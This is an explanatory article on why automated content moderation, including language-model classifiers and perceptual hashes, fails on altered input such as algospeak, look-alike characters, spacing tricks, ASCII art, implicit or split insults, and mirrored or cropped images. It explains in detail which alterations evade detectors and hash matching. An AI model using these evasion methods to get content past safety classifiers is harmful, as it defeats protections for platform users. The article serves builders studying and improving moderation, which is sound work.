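# Robustness of automated content moderation to altered and obfuscated input

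## How automated moderation works and what altered input is

Content moderation means checking what people post on a platform against its rules and removing, hiding or labelling whatever breaks them. Large services receive more posts than people can read, so software makes many of the decisions. That software can fail on altered input, which is content whose form has changed but whose meaning to a person has not. Examples include a respelt word and a screenshot of a picture the software would otherwise have caught. A moderation system is robust to the extent that its decisions stay the same when only the form changes.

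### One post, from upload to appeal

The social network Bluesky is a convenient example because it publishes its moderation labels as a public stream. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 10.7 million labels that posts received in 2025, along with the open-source part of the moderation software.

Preprocessing is everything a moderation system does to content before classifying it, such as resizing an image, transcribing speech or splitting text into tokens (the short strings of characters that a language model processes). Bluesky's system, for example, splits a video into frames and handles each frame as a separate image.

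A platform can then compare the item with material it has already judged. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes software that acts on a new item if it matches or nearly matches a known violation, which suits memes and hoaxes that are copied in huge numbers. For images and video, the comparison often uses a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that changes only slightly when the content does.

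Moderating new material requires a classifier, a model that scores how likely the material is to violate the rules. Bluesky sends images to a commercial service called Hive. According to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), Hive returns 128 scores for different visual classes, and a separate program called Automod uses fixed rules to turn some of them into labels. The lowest score at which the system acts is called the threshold. It is 0.90 for the "porn" label, which is based on the sexual activity score, and 0.96 for the self-harm label.

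Some classifiers do not work from fixed visual classes. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026), who co-founded a firm that develops moderation models, contrasts classifiers that learn from labelled examples with language models that take the written policy as part of their input. A platform can change what the language model looks for by editing the policy, whereas the older classifiers need new examples and retraining.

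The score can lead to something other than immediate removal. At Meta, one system makes the prediction and another decides whether to delete the item, demote it or escalate it, which means sending it to a person. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) formalises a common rule that sets two thresholds and escalates items whose scores fall between them. On Bluesky, the delay before a label appears indicates whether software or a person applied it. The median delay was 5.5 seconds for "porn" and 8.4 days for "rude", which Bluesky's transparency report confirms is applied by hand.

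Reviewers can use context that a classifier may lack. For example, a racial slur can be hate speech from one person and self-empowerment from another, as Meta's *How review teams work* explains. But language models took over roughly half of Meta's human review requests in 2025, and the company planned to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which cites the Financial Times. Meta reserves the most complex and high-impact decisions for people, according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports staff complaints that the new systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, alongside Meta's figures of 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and 10% more violations found. Both accounts could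 be true, since Meta's figures are averages, which can improve while results in some languages get worse.

The last stage is the appeal. Bluesky has a label for sexual themes in drawn or rendered art, and moderators applied it mainly when artists appealed against automatic labels that had misclassified their work. Appeals correct only wrongful action, because nobody appeals when the system misses a post. A missed post is usually reviewed again only if another user reports it, and at Meta software handles some of those reports too.

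### Counting the errors

Singh and colleagues also drew 1,000 random posts from Bluesky. Two of the researchers judged each post, and a third settled disagreements.

| | Bluesky labelled it | Bluesky did not label it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 6 | 21 | 27 |
| Acceptable | 0 | 973 | 973 |
| Total | 6 | 994 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of violating items that the system lets through, which here was 21 of 27, or 78%. Recall is the share of violating items that it catches, which was 6 of 27, or 22%. The false-flag rate is the share of acceptable items that the system wrongly acts on, which was 0 of 973. Precision is the share of flagged items that violate the rules, which was 6 of 6.

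Six posts are far too few to establish perfect precision. In a separate sample of 1,000 already labeled posts, the researchers agreed with 83.7% of the labels. Most of the 78% miss rate comes from posts that no automated label covered. Of the 27 unsafe posts, 17 fell under labels such as "rude" that people apply by hand, mostly after a report, and none of the 17 had received one. The automated labels should have covered the other ten, and the system caught six of those, so the image pipeline missed only four.

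Lowering a threshold catches more violations but also flags more acceptable posts. To examine posts just below Bluesky's thresholds, Singh and colleagues ran Automod on 336 unlabelled image posts that closely resembled labelled ones. It left 289 unflagged, and two annotators judged 36 of those unsafe. For 22 of the 36, a class that the rules check had scored between 0.55 and its threshold. Lowering every threshold to 0.55 would have caught all 22, but it would also have flagged any harmless film still or body art in the same range. It would have missed the other 14, whose high scores were in classes that no rule used.

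How much a lower threshold costs depends on how rare violations are. If *p* is the share of items that violate the rules, *r* the recall and *f* the false-flag rate, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 0.29% of tweets on one day in September 2022 were hateful. At that rate, a hypothetical classifier that caught 80% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 1% of all others would have a precision of about 19%, meaning that about four in five of its flags would be wrong.

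Real classifiers had this problem on the same tweets. The study used 540,000 of them, annotated by trained native speakers, and no threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any of the eight languages. GPT-5.1, which newer language models have since overtaken, reached high recall only at very low precision. The scores were still useful for deciding which tweets people should read first, because about half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores.

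An operator therefore has to choose which error to limit. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a production system that screens for low-quality content and sets its threshold to meet a target miss rate. Items below the threshold pass automatically, items at or above it go towards human review, and the operator audits a sample of what passed. The operator needs such a sample to know whether the miss rate is still on target.

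### Where altered input comes from

Some altered input is obfuscation, meaning that someone changed it on purpose to avoid detection. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, a 2026 study, found coded terms, a form of obfuscation, in the text of at least 11.05% of the potentially harmful teen videos it collected from Douyin and Kwai, two short-video apps.

Obfuscation is limited by the need for the intended audience to understand the message. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, borrow a distinction from linguistics between the addressees of an utterance and its bystanders. The writer wants the human addressees to understand the message, but not the moderation software, which is a bystander. They altered twenty sentences of COVID-19 misinformation to increasing degrees and gave the results to seven language models. Both detection and recovery of the original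 meaning generally fell as alteration increased. Because language models stood in for human readers, the experiment is better evidence of a trade-off between evading detection and being understood than of the point at which people would stop understanding.

Ordinary variation includes writing in dialect, mixing two languages in a sentence and sharing pictures as screenshots, which people usually do without thinking about moderation. Coded words for sensitive subjects, known as algospeak, are harder to classify. BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) gives the examples "unalived" for "killed" and "seggs" for "sex". *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* lists sex education, drug policy and activism among the subjects where platform rules shape how people talk. A sex educator who writes "seggs" hopes to get past a filter, so by motive alone this is obfuscation.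 For someone building a moderation system, it belongs with ordinary variation, because the post breaks no rule and should stay up.

Users also adopt algospeak because of what they believe about moderation, which may not match what the software does. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, examined the captions of more than 200,000 Chinese-language film-recap videos from 96 YouTube channels. Creators whose videos carried embedded advertisements altered fewer words overall, but more on a few topics that had drawn explicit warnings. Zhao attributes the alterations partly to a lack of trust between users and platforms. Calhoun and Fawcett (2023), in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, found that self-censored spellings on TikTok had spread to posts at little risk of removal, where they serve as wordplay, social commentary or a sign of political alignment.

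A coded word is therefore poor evidence of a violation by itself. A classifier that treats every "seggs" as an offence will flag the educator, while one that was not trained on the word may miss a post that breaks the rules.

The last source of altered input is the platform's own processing, which can change a post even when the user has done nothing unusual. Shrinking a photograph can make the caption inside it illegible. A system that samples a few frames from a video can skip the one needed to judge the video, and speech recognition can transcribe a word incorrectly. These changes affect acceptable and violating posts alike, but the system's builder can inspect them because the builder chose the steps that cause them.

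A small change can also alter what a post means, which limits how far a system can ignore differences in form. Meta's 2022 account shows three similar images: a misleading health post, a screenshot of that post with a computer's menu bar across the top, and a near-identical image in which two changed words make the headline true. The screenshot should get the same decision as the original, but the third image should not.

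### Why clean test data says little

Developers usually test a classifier on a fixed collection of labelled items, most of them in standard form. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared results on such collections with results on a random sample of one day's tweets, using average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Models averaged 87.2% on purpose-built test sentences, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the real tweets. Part of the drop occurs because average precision falls when violations are rarer, even if the classifier separates the two classes equally well. The study also found other causes, including confusion between hateful and merely offensive language. The best models averaged 23.1% on the real tweets in five European languages and 9.3% in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish.

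*HateDay* did not isolate altered input, but a little algebra shows how a test can hide it. Let *a* be the share of violating items that arrive altered. The overall miss rate is then

(1 − *a*) × (miss rate on clean items) + *a* × (miss rate on altered items).

Suppose a classifier misses 10% of clean violations and 90% of altered ones. If 1% of the violations in the test set are altered, the measured miss rate is 10.8%, which looks acceptable. If 11% are altered, about the share of videos with coded terms in the Douyin and Kwai study, the miss rate is 18.8%, and if 30% are altered, it is 34%. The share of obfuscated violations can also grow as users learn what gets past the classifier, and a test set cannot contain spellings invented after it was assembled. A test set of mostly standard English will also have few examples of dialects and mixed languages, even though these already existed.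 Damage from processing can be missing entirely if the developer tests on original files while the live system classifies compressed copies.

All of this stems from a difference in what people and models receive. A person reads a rendered page, where software has turned character codes into shapes and placed the words beside pictures and earlier replies. A text classifier receives the codes, split into tokens. Two characters that look the same on screen can have different codes and so produce different tokens, and an unfamiliar spelling can break into fragments that were rare in the model's training data. An image classifier receives a grid of pixel values, often at a reduced size. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) concerns signals that are obvious to human readers but register only weakly with automated moderators.

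Input can lose context as well as form. Bluesky's largely automated self-harm label was applied to posts that shared an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back to protest the erasure of slavery's history. People also do worse on reduced input. When Singh and colleagues judged replies without the surrounding thread, they agreed with 71.5% of Bluesky's labels, compared with 90.9% for posts that started a thread. Some of the difference arises because replies attract more of the subjective labels, such as "rude", but even among the automated labels, agreement was 79.5% for replies and 91.9% for other posts.

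Anyone who builds or judges a moderation system therefore faces two questions. The first is what a builder can do at each step, from cleaning the input to choosing which cases people review, so that a change of form does not change the decision. The second is whether those steps together are enough, since an alteration that gets past one may get past the others too.

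## Identifying how altered text defeats a classifier

When a moderation team finds a hostile post that its classifier missed, it first has to work out what in the text caused the miss, because a fix for misspellings will not catch an implied insult. Text alterations differ in what they change. Some change the characters in a word, the spaces around it or how the text appears on screen. Some replace a word with one that sounds like it, or write it in another script. Others keep standard spelling but only imply the hostile meaning, or spread it over several messages.

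### From characters to a score

"What a fool" is a mild insult, and a toxicity classifier, which scores text for abuse, should give it a fairly high score. First, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each token with an identifying number. The model then looks up a vector for each number, a list of values learned in training. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) explain in *TokSuite* that what enters the vocabulary depends mostly on frequency, so a common word is usually one token and a rare string becomes several.

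The word "fool" is common enough to be a single token in many vocabularies. Swapping its last two letters gives "folo", which a tokenizer might split into "fol" and "o". Neither piece had much to do with foolishness in the model's training text.

The effect on the score is easiest to follow in logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier. It adds up one learned weight per token and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

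score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + sum of the token weights)),

where *b* is a constant that sets the score of a neutral text. Suppose that *b* is −3, that "fool" has a weight of 5 and that every other token has a weight of 0. "What a fool" then scores 0.88 and "what a folo" scores 0.05. Any threshold between those values stops the first and passes the second, although a reader takes the same meaning from both.

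Neural classifiers combine vectors in context instead of adding fixed weights, so the words around a damaged one can make up for some of the loss, but they still start from the same tokens. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2019), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, pointed out that a small character change can move a word's vector far in an unpredictable direction. The same letter swap in two different words can move their vectors in unrelated directions, so the model has no single correction to learn. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports the effect in a detector of AI-written text, whose mean score fell from 0.98 to 0.59 when look-alike letters turned common tokens into rare or unknown ones.

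Broken tokens can also cause false flags. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly", normally one token, mistyped as "asssembly". The tokenizer can then produce "ass", a mild swear word, and "sembly", a fragment that is rare in the model's training data. A crude classifier could raise the score of a post about a school assembly because of this split.

To find out how much the tokenizer itself contributes to the problem, Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen language models with the same design, starting values and training data sources, but a different tokenizer for each. They then tested the models on easy multiple-choice questions in five languages, both in standard form and with alterations written by native speakers. Typing errors and similar noise hurt the models more in the other languages than in English, and every tokenizer did badly with decorative Unicode characters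 such as letters inside circles. A tokenizer that works on single bytes, and so has no long tokens to break, was much less affected by alterations than the standard kind. The differences persisted across model sizes. These were small models answering general questions, so the results do not give miss rates for moderation, but they suggest that a builder cannot count on a larger model to make up for a tokenizer that handles altered text badly.

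### Altered characters and spelling

In 2019, Kurita and colleagues tested toxicity classifiers on altered text. They listed the words most strongly associated with abuse in a large public collection of comments, then altered those words in a separate set of test comments and appended harmless text. They did not need access to the classifiers to do this. For a classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018, recall fell from 0.91 to 0.60 on Wikipedia comments and from 0.72 to 0.34 on tweets. Ten people rated the toxicity of a sample of the comments, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the original and altered versions.

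Altering characters caused nearly all of the drop in recall, because it removes the signal a word gives the classifier, while extra text only dilutes it. On the Wikipedia comments, BERT's recall was 0.61 when only the characters changed and 0.88 when the researchers only added harmless text.

Seven years later, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ContiGuard*, found similar weaknesses in more recent detectors. They applied nine kinds of alteration to English comments, half of them toxic and half acceptable. They tested Google's Perspective API, OpenAI's Moderation service and seven open models. The last column averages all nine detectors.

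| Alteration | Perspective accuracy (%) | OpenAI Moderation accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy of nine detectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols inserted in words | 77.2 | 66.2 | 61.0 |
| Letters repeated | 64.6 | 52.2 | 56.2 |
| Letters swapped | 70.5 | 61.1 | 58.2 |
| Letters removed | 60.5 | 56.5 | 56.3 |
| Look-alike characters | 64.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| Letters masked with symbols | 63.3 | 59.4 | 57.1 |
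| Abbreviations and slang | 50.9 | 51.0 | 52.6 |
| Authoritative introduction added | 66.4 | 84.5 | 68.9 |
| Unrelated words added | 64.4 | 81.1 | 75.3 |

Before alteration, the detectors' accuracy on the same comments ranged from roughly 72% to 89%. Guessing would score 50%, so several of the scores on the altered comments are close to useless. With equal numbers of toxic and acceptable comments, the miss rate and the false-flag rate add up to twice the error rate. For abbreviations, that sum averages about 95%, so a detector with average accuracy and no false flags would miss about 95% of the toxic comments.

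The pattern across the rows agrees with the 2019 result. Detectors did best when the alteration only added text and left the insult intact. They did worst on abbreviations and slang, where there is no misspelt word to correct, so the detector must already have learned what the term means.

An average across detectors can also hide one that performs well. On look-alike characters, eight of the nine detectors scored between 50% and 65%, but the multilingual version of an open model called Detoxify scored 82.5%. A vocabulary that covers several scripts may explain the higher score, although *ContiGuard* does not test this. A builder has to measure each class of alteration on the detector in use, because its score on one class is a poor guide to its score on another.

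These figures overstate how often altered posts get through on a real platform, because Kang and colleagues kept only altered comments that had already got past detectors such as a safety-trained Llama 3. They also tested GPT-4o-mini, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2024, which was 85.8% accurate on the original comments and 69.5% accurate on the altered ones. It reached 80.1% on NoisyHate, a separate collection of alterations that real users wrote, and the researchers attribute the higher accuracy to the milder alterations in that collection.

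The main change since 2019 is that large language models handle the most familiar respellings well. Fillies and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of their misinformation sentences after they had respelt about half of the words as non-words. They attribute this to well-established conventions, such as writing "3" for "e". The improvement is uneven across models. In *Read Over the Lines*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2024) found miss rates for simple character substitution from 28% for OpenAI's o1-preview to 100% for some smaller open models.

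Research on tokenizers offers some explanation for the better results. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) fed Chinese text to the language model Qwen-2.5-7B one character at a time instead of in its usual tokens, and performance on mathematics and general knowledge fell by only about 3%. *Say Anything but This* (2026) found that language models rarely repair a poor split, but it measured this by comparing how many tokens a word took up in the input and in the output. Both findings can hold, because a model can answer correctly from a poor split without converting it to the usual tokens.

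The older weakness remains because small BERT-type classifiers are still in use, and several of the detectors in the table are of this type. A platform that runs one of them on every post and a large language model on only a few still has much of the 2019 problem where it makes most of its decisions.

### Spacing and layout

A space inside a word defeats a classifier more reliably than a misspelling does. As Altıntaş and colleagues explain, most tokenizers first split text at spaces, so no token can span one. With these tokenizers, "fo ol" cannot produce the token for "fool", however often the split form appeared in training. In the logistic regression example, the space removes the weight of 5 and lowers the score to 0.05, though a person would still read "fool" almost without noticing the space.

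Languages differ in how much alteration their readers tolerate. Korean has flexible spacing and groups its letters into syllable blocks, which readers can often put back in order. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied alterations that Korean speakers had used on sites such as Google Maps and Booking.com. They sorted the alterations into five classes: changes that preserve the sound, changes that preserve the appearance, switches to another script, rearranged syllables or spaces, and added symbols. They then used these classes to build KOTOX, a collection of toxic and neutral sentences in original and altered form. Each altered sentence combines two to four of the classes.

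In KOTOX, XLM-R, a multilingual model already trained to detect toxicity, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 79.3 on the original sentences and 56.8 on the altered ones. Further training on unaltered Korean sentences raised the first score to 95.1 but lowered the second to 53.7. A developer who tested only on unaltered text would have seen a large improvement and missed the slight decline on disguised abuse.

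Lee and colleagues compared the classes using another model, HateBERT, after training it on altered sentences. It made errors on 27% of sentences with sound-preserving changes, 29% with look-alikes, 29% with switched scripts, 35% with rearranged syllables or spaces, and 36% with added symbols. Each sentence contained several kinds of alteration, so these percentages do not isolate the effect of any one kind. They still give a reason to test spacing separately from spelling, because a developer who thinks of obfuscation as misspelling may not test spacing at all.

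Native speakers had little trouble with the same material. Three of them restored 500 altered sentences and scored 82 out of 100 on a measure of character overlap with the originals. GPT-4.1, given five worked examples, scored 53 on the same measure for neutral sentences.

A text classifier receives no information about layout, because the tokenizer receives the text as one long line of characters. If someone draws a large letter out of punctuation marks, a reader recognises the letter, but the classifier receives only a run of punctuation. A spelling corrector does not help, because no word is misspelt.

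The ToxASCII benchmark of Berezin and colleagues presents abusive words drawn as shapes, and all ten language models and all three dedicated moderation tools tested failed to detect the abuse. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* found that more than 86% of people could recognise harmful text in visual layouts that ten moderation systems flagged less than 1% of the time. Both studies built their material to get past detectors, so neither shows how common such posts are.

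### Sound-alike words and other scripts

A misspelling usually produces rare tokens, but a sound-alike can produce an ordinary word with its own meaning, which sends the classifier a clear but wrong signal. *Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a mild Chinese example. A comment accuses someone of "ineffective speech", and replacing one character with another of the same sound turns this into "ineffective salt". Chinese readers can recover the intended word from the sound and the sentence, but the classifier receives a common token for salt, which has no connection with insults, so the score falls.

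Kurita and colleagues gave "duck" as an English example of the problem, since it can stand in for a swear word or mean the bird. A list of banned spellings cannot separate the two uses because both are spelled the same. Only the neighbouring words distinguish them, and a short post may have very few.

Fillies and colleagues tested these cases separately, altering up to five words in each sentence and estimating how many alterations it took before a model missed half of the misinformation. Only one of the seven models reached that point when the respelling produced a non-word, but six did when it produced another real word. All seven reached it with code words, which replace a term with an unrelated one, typically after two or three substitutions. Simple phonetic spellings such as "Kovit" for "Covid" made little difference to most models.

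Code words also take more effort from the writer, who has to teach them to the audience first. GPT-4o-mini correctly restored the original from a single unfamiliar code word in only 40% of cases, and a person outside the group would presumably struggle too. Because a term has to circulate before it is useful, a moderation team's reviewers can learn it by following the community, the same way its members do. The experiment used only English sentences on one subject, so the numbers of words may not hold for other languages or subjects.

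Mixing scripts can defeat a classifier for another reason. A Korean sentence may contain a verb stem in Latin letters, or a Chinese one may mix simplified and traditional characters. The sound or meaning stays the same for a reader who knows both scripts, but the tokens come from different parts of the vocabulary. If the training data seldom combined the two scripts, the model has learned little about the combination.

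Much altered text is ordinary variation in how people type. Altıntaş and colleagues cover Turkish typed on an English keyboard, where "ş" becomes "s", and Chinese written in Latin letters, which they describe as essential to daily communication but rare in training data. A rule that treated mixed scripts as evidence of obfuscation would affect bilingual users most, and some of their posts may need a reviewer who reads both languages.

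### Meaning left implicit

All the alterations so far change the form of a word. *Harder to Defend* also includes an insult made entirely of common, correctly spelt and inoffensive words: "His keyboard is probably busier than his brain." A tokenizer splits it into familiar tokens, none of which has much weight as a sign of abuse, so the logistic regression classifier gives it 0.05, the same score as a neutral remark. To score the sentence correctly, a model has to infer that saying a man types more than he thinks means calling him stupid.

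Kang and colleagues compared the effect of indirect hostility with the effect of altered characters. They trained a language model to write toxic replies to Chinese discussion topics, then trained it further to make the hostility more indirect. They rewrote the indirect replies in four ways, using sound-alike characters, swapped characters, traditional characters or emoji, and ran seven detectors on each set. The study's "attack success rate" is the miss rate, because it counts only replies that an independent check had confirmed as toxic.

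| Replies | GPT-5.4 miss rate (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 miss rate (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro miss rate (%) | Qwen3-8B miss rate (%) | Mean of all seven detectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 55.9 | 55.2 | 70.9 | 32.6 | 59.5 |
| Toxic and more implicit | 67.5 | 64.9 | 79.2 | 44.8 | 68.4 |
| Implicit, with the surface rewritten | 68.8 | 67.8 | 78.7 | 46.7 | 69.5 |

The other three detectors were DeepSeek-R1 and the commercial moderation services of Tencent and Baidu. Both services missed more than 90% of the final set.

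Making the replies more implicit raised the average miss rate by 8.9 percentage points, and rewriting the surface added 1.1. The four language models in the table missed an average of 64.1% of the replies before any rewriting, so their high miss rates afterward don't show that surface rewriting is very effective. Averaged over the four models, those rates ranged from 63.6% for emoji, slightly below the original rate, to 68.1% for sound-alikes, four points above it.

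In this experiment, rewriting the messages made them only slightly harder to detect but considerably less natural. People rated the implicit replies 4.20 out of 5 for naturalness and the rewritten ones 3.59.

In the Chinese data, a tool that restored every rewritten character before classification would only lower the average miss rate from 69.5% to 68.4%. On the *ContiGuard* comments, however, perfect repair could raise GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 69.5% to 85.8%. How much repair helps a platform therefore depends on why its classifier misses posts. A team can easily estimate the benefit by collecting missed posts, having someone rewrite them in standard spelling and running them through the classifier again. Posts that it still misses need a better classifier, more context or a human reviewer.

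Surface changes may still matter, because Kang and colleagues applied them only to replies that were already indirect and had few telltale words left to disguise. Changing "fool" to "folo" removes the word that gives the insult away, but the sentence about the keyboard has no such word. They did not apply the same rewriting to the more direct replies, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

The larger increase, from implicitness, also calls for some caution. It compares 725 toxic replies from the earlier stage with 1,055 different ones from the later stage. The training also rewarded the model for evading another detector, so the later replies are probably harder to catch than the indirect insults that people write unaided.

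The seven detectors missed an average of 52% to 60% of toxic messages even in five public Chinese datasets that the researchers had not altered. Some of these misses probably reflect disagreement about what counts as toxic. In one published example, someone replying in a discussion of hiring discrimination remarks that an employer just picked the most beautiful female graduate, which could be a sexist remark or a complaint about sexism. The comparison also omits the detectors' false-flag rates, so Qwen's miss rate might be lower because it flags more messages of every kind.

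The effect also depended on the kind of hostility. When replies were rewritten to be more implicit, GPT-5.4's miss rate rose from 44% to 51% on those derived from direct attacks, and from 60% to 83% on those derived from sarcastic posts. Sarcastic writers say the opposite of what they mean, so their individual words can push the score in the wrong direction. Larger models did not reliably perform better. Among Qwen3 models, the one with 14 billion parameters missed more than the one with 8 billion, and the one with 32 billion still missed 51% of the rewritten replies.

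### Meaning spread over several messages

An insult can also be split across two messages, with neither insulting on its own. Suppose someone posts "What do you call a person who never gets the joke?" in a group chat and, a moment later, "Tom." A classifier that handles one message at a time tokenizes both correctly and gives each a low score, which is reasonable for each message alone. The error is in scoring the messages separately rather than together.

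For the same reason, improving the classifier may not help. No amount of training will let it recover an insult from the single word "Tom". If the system supplies both messages together, the classifier has the necessary information, but it still has to infer the connection, as it does with the sentence about the keyboard.

*ContiGuard*, KOTOX and *Harder to Defend* all test single texts, so none of them provides a miss rate for this class. Indirect evidence suggests that missing context matters. In *Harder to Defend*, the people who rated the replies for harmfulness could see the discussion topic, but the detectors received only the reply. Some of the detectors' apparent failures to understand implicit hostility may therefore have occurred because they weren't given the topic. Similarly, the Bluesky researchers agreed with the platform's labels less often when they judged replies without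 the thread.

Supplying more context makes each decision slower and more expensive because there is more text to process, and a harmless reply in a hostile thread may score as more harmful because of the messages around it. The system also needs a way to choose which message to act on when the messages break a rule only in combination. In the example, removing either the riddle or "Tom." would leave a message that breaks no rule.

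## Identifying how altered images, video and audio defeat detection

Platforms check images, video and audio in two ways, and an alteration that defeats one may not affect the other. The first is to compare an upload with a list of known violations, which works only if the copy is still measurably close to the original. The second is to run a classifier, which can assess new material as long as it can still detect the features it learned in training. If someone mirrors a known violent photograph, for example, the copy may no longer match anything on the list, but a classifier may score it as highly as the original because it shows the same violence. A team investigating a missed image therefore has to check first whether it was a copy of something on the list.

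### How a perceptual hash works

Comparing files bit by bit finds only exact copies, because saving a photograph again at a different quality changes much of its data. A perceptual hash is instead based on the picture's appearance. PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* reports the usual steps as described by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. Software converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it, divides it into squares and gives each square a value based on its brightness relative to its neighbours.

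Suppose shrinking leaves two rows of five squares, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 255 (white). The software compares each square with the one to its right, and writes 1 if the left square is brighter and 0 if it is not.

| Row | Brightness of the five squares | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 200, 180, 90, 95, 40 | 1101 |
| Bottom | 90, 60, 75, 120, 30 | 1001 |

Together the rows give the hash 11011001. The distance between two hashes is the number of positions where their bits differ. Making the whole picture slightly brighter changes none of the comparisons, so the distance is 0. Compression might turn the 90 and 95 in the top row into 94 and 93, which reverses one comparison and gives a distance of 1. Mirroring the picture reverses the order of the squares in each row, and the hash becomes 01000110, at a distance of 6. Cropping also changes the hash, because the remaining part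 of the picture now fills all the squares and each square covers a different part of the scene.

Platforms use longer and more refined hashes. Meta's PDQ derives 256 bits from the coarse patterns of light and dark in a 64 × 64 greyscale image. Apple's NeuralHash, announced in 2021 for detecting child sexual abuse material, runs the picture through a neural network and reduces the output to 96 bits. Microsoft's PhotoDNA produces 1,152 bits. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 70 companies use PhotoDNA.

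### Setting the match threshold

The match threshold is the largest distance at which the system treats two pictures as copies. In the example, a threshold of 1 catches the compressed copy, but only a threshold of 6 catches the mirrored one. The cost is that unrelated pictures start to match too. If each bit of an unrelated picture's hash agrees with the original by chance half the time, the probability of a false match is

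P(false match) = [C(*k*, 0) + C(*k*, 1) + … + C(*k*, *t*)] / 2^*k*,

where *k* is the number of bits, *t* is the threshold and C(*k*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* bits differ. With 8 bits, a threshold of 0 gives 1/256, or 0.4%. A threshold of 1 gives 3.5%, and a threshold of 6 gives 96.5%, so a system that caught the mirrored copy would also flag nearly everything else.

With a longer hash, copies can differ by many more bits before unrelated pictures start to match. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) used PDQ to compare video frames and counted two frames as a match if at most 31 of the 256 bits differed. By the formula, an unrelated picture would fall within that limit less than once in a trillion trillion comparisons. Whether the limit is high enough to catch edited copies depends on how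 many bits ordinary editing changes.

### Which ordinary edits break a match

The largest public test of how edits affect image hashes is McKeown and Buchanan's *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022). They made seven edited versions of each of 250,000 photographs from a collection of a million Flickr images, and measured the distance between the hashes of each original and its edited copies. For comparison, they also measured about 50 million pairs of different photographs. The table gives the average distances for two of the six hashes they tested.

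| Edit | PDQ (bits of 256) | PDQ (% of bits) | NeuralHash (% of bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved as a low-quality JPEG | 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Enlarged to 150% | 6 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Reduced to a thumbnail | 18 | 7.2 | 8.1 |
| Small visible watermark added | 26 | 10.3 | 5.5 |
| 5% cropped from each side | 83 | 32.6 | 6.1 |
| Black border added | 101 | 39.5 | 7.6 |
| Mirrored | 127 | 49.8 | 28.2 |
| Different photographs | 128 | 50.0 | 49.7 |

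With a threshold of 31 bits, PDQ would catch most copies with the first four edits and almost none with the other three. Individual copies can also differ greatly from the average. One compressed copy was 114 bits from its original, nearly as far as an unrelated picture.

Widening the threshold to 90 bits would catch roughly two-thirds of the cropped copies, if their distances follow a bell curve. But by the formula, the chance of a false match with any one listed image would rise to about 1.2 in a million. A platform with a million images on its list would then average more than one false match per innocent upload. Kazempourradi and colleagues say a service with millions of items needs a rate of one in ten million comparisons or lower.

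A simpler way to catch mirrored images is to hash each upload in all eight combinations of quarter turns and mirroring. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested a variant of PDQ that does this. Checking all eight versions multiplies the chance of a false match by at most eight, which matters little at a matching threshold of 31 bits. The method doesn't help with crops or borders, because they can be any size.

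NeuralHash held up much better against crops and borders. This may be because developers typically train such networks to give similar outputs for a picture and a transformed copy, though Apple has published few details of the training. Larger changes still affected it. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, applied basic edits to about 1.28 million images. Mirroring from left to right changed 29% of the bits, close to the 28% in the table. Rotating a picture by one degree changed just over 5%, and by 32 degrees more than 30%. Doubling the contrast changed about 37%, while moderate compression changed only about 2%. Apple has since updated NeuralHash, so these figures describe the first version.

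Neither study tested PhotoDNA, which McKeown and Buchanan call the de facto standard for detecting child sexual abuse material. Microsoft controls access to it, and Kazempourradi and colleagues left it out because its licence covers only child-safety work. Madden and colleagues tested it, but against deliberate tampering, and its resistance varied widely with the method. A platform that uses PhotoDNA therefore has to measure for itself how ordinary crops and borders affect detection.

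Newer hashes build on larger neural networks. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called DinoHash and compares it with NeuralHash on simulated screenshots. The researchers made these by cropping 20% from each side of an image, compressing the result heavily and applying a further edit such as blurring. DinoHash kept more of its bits unchanged than NeuralHash did. But the researchers calculated DinoHash's false-match rate from the coin-toss formula instead of measuring it, because the predicted rate was too small to observe.

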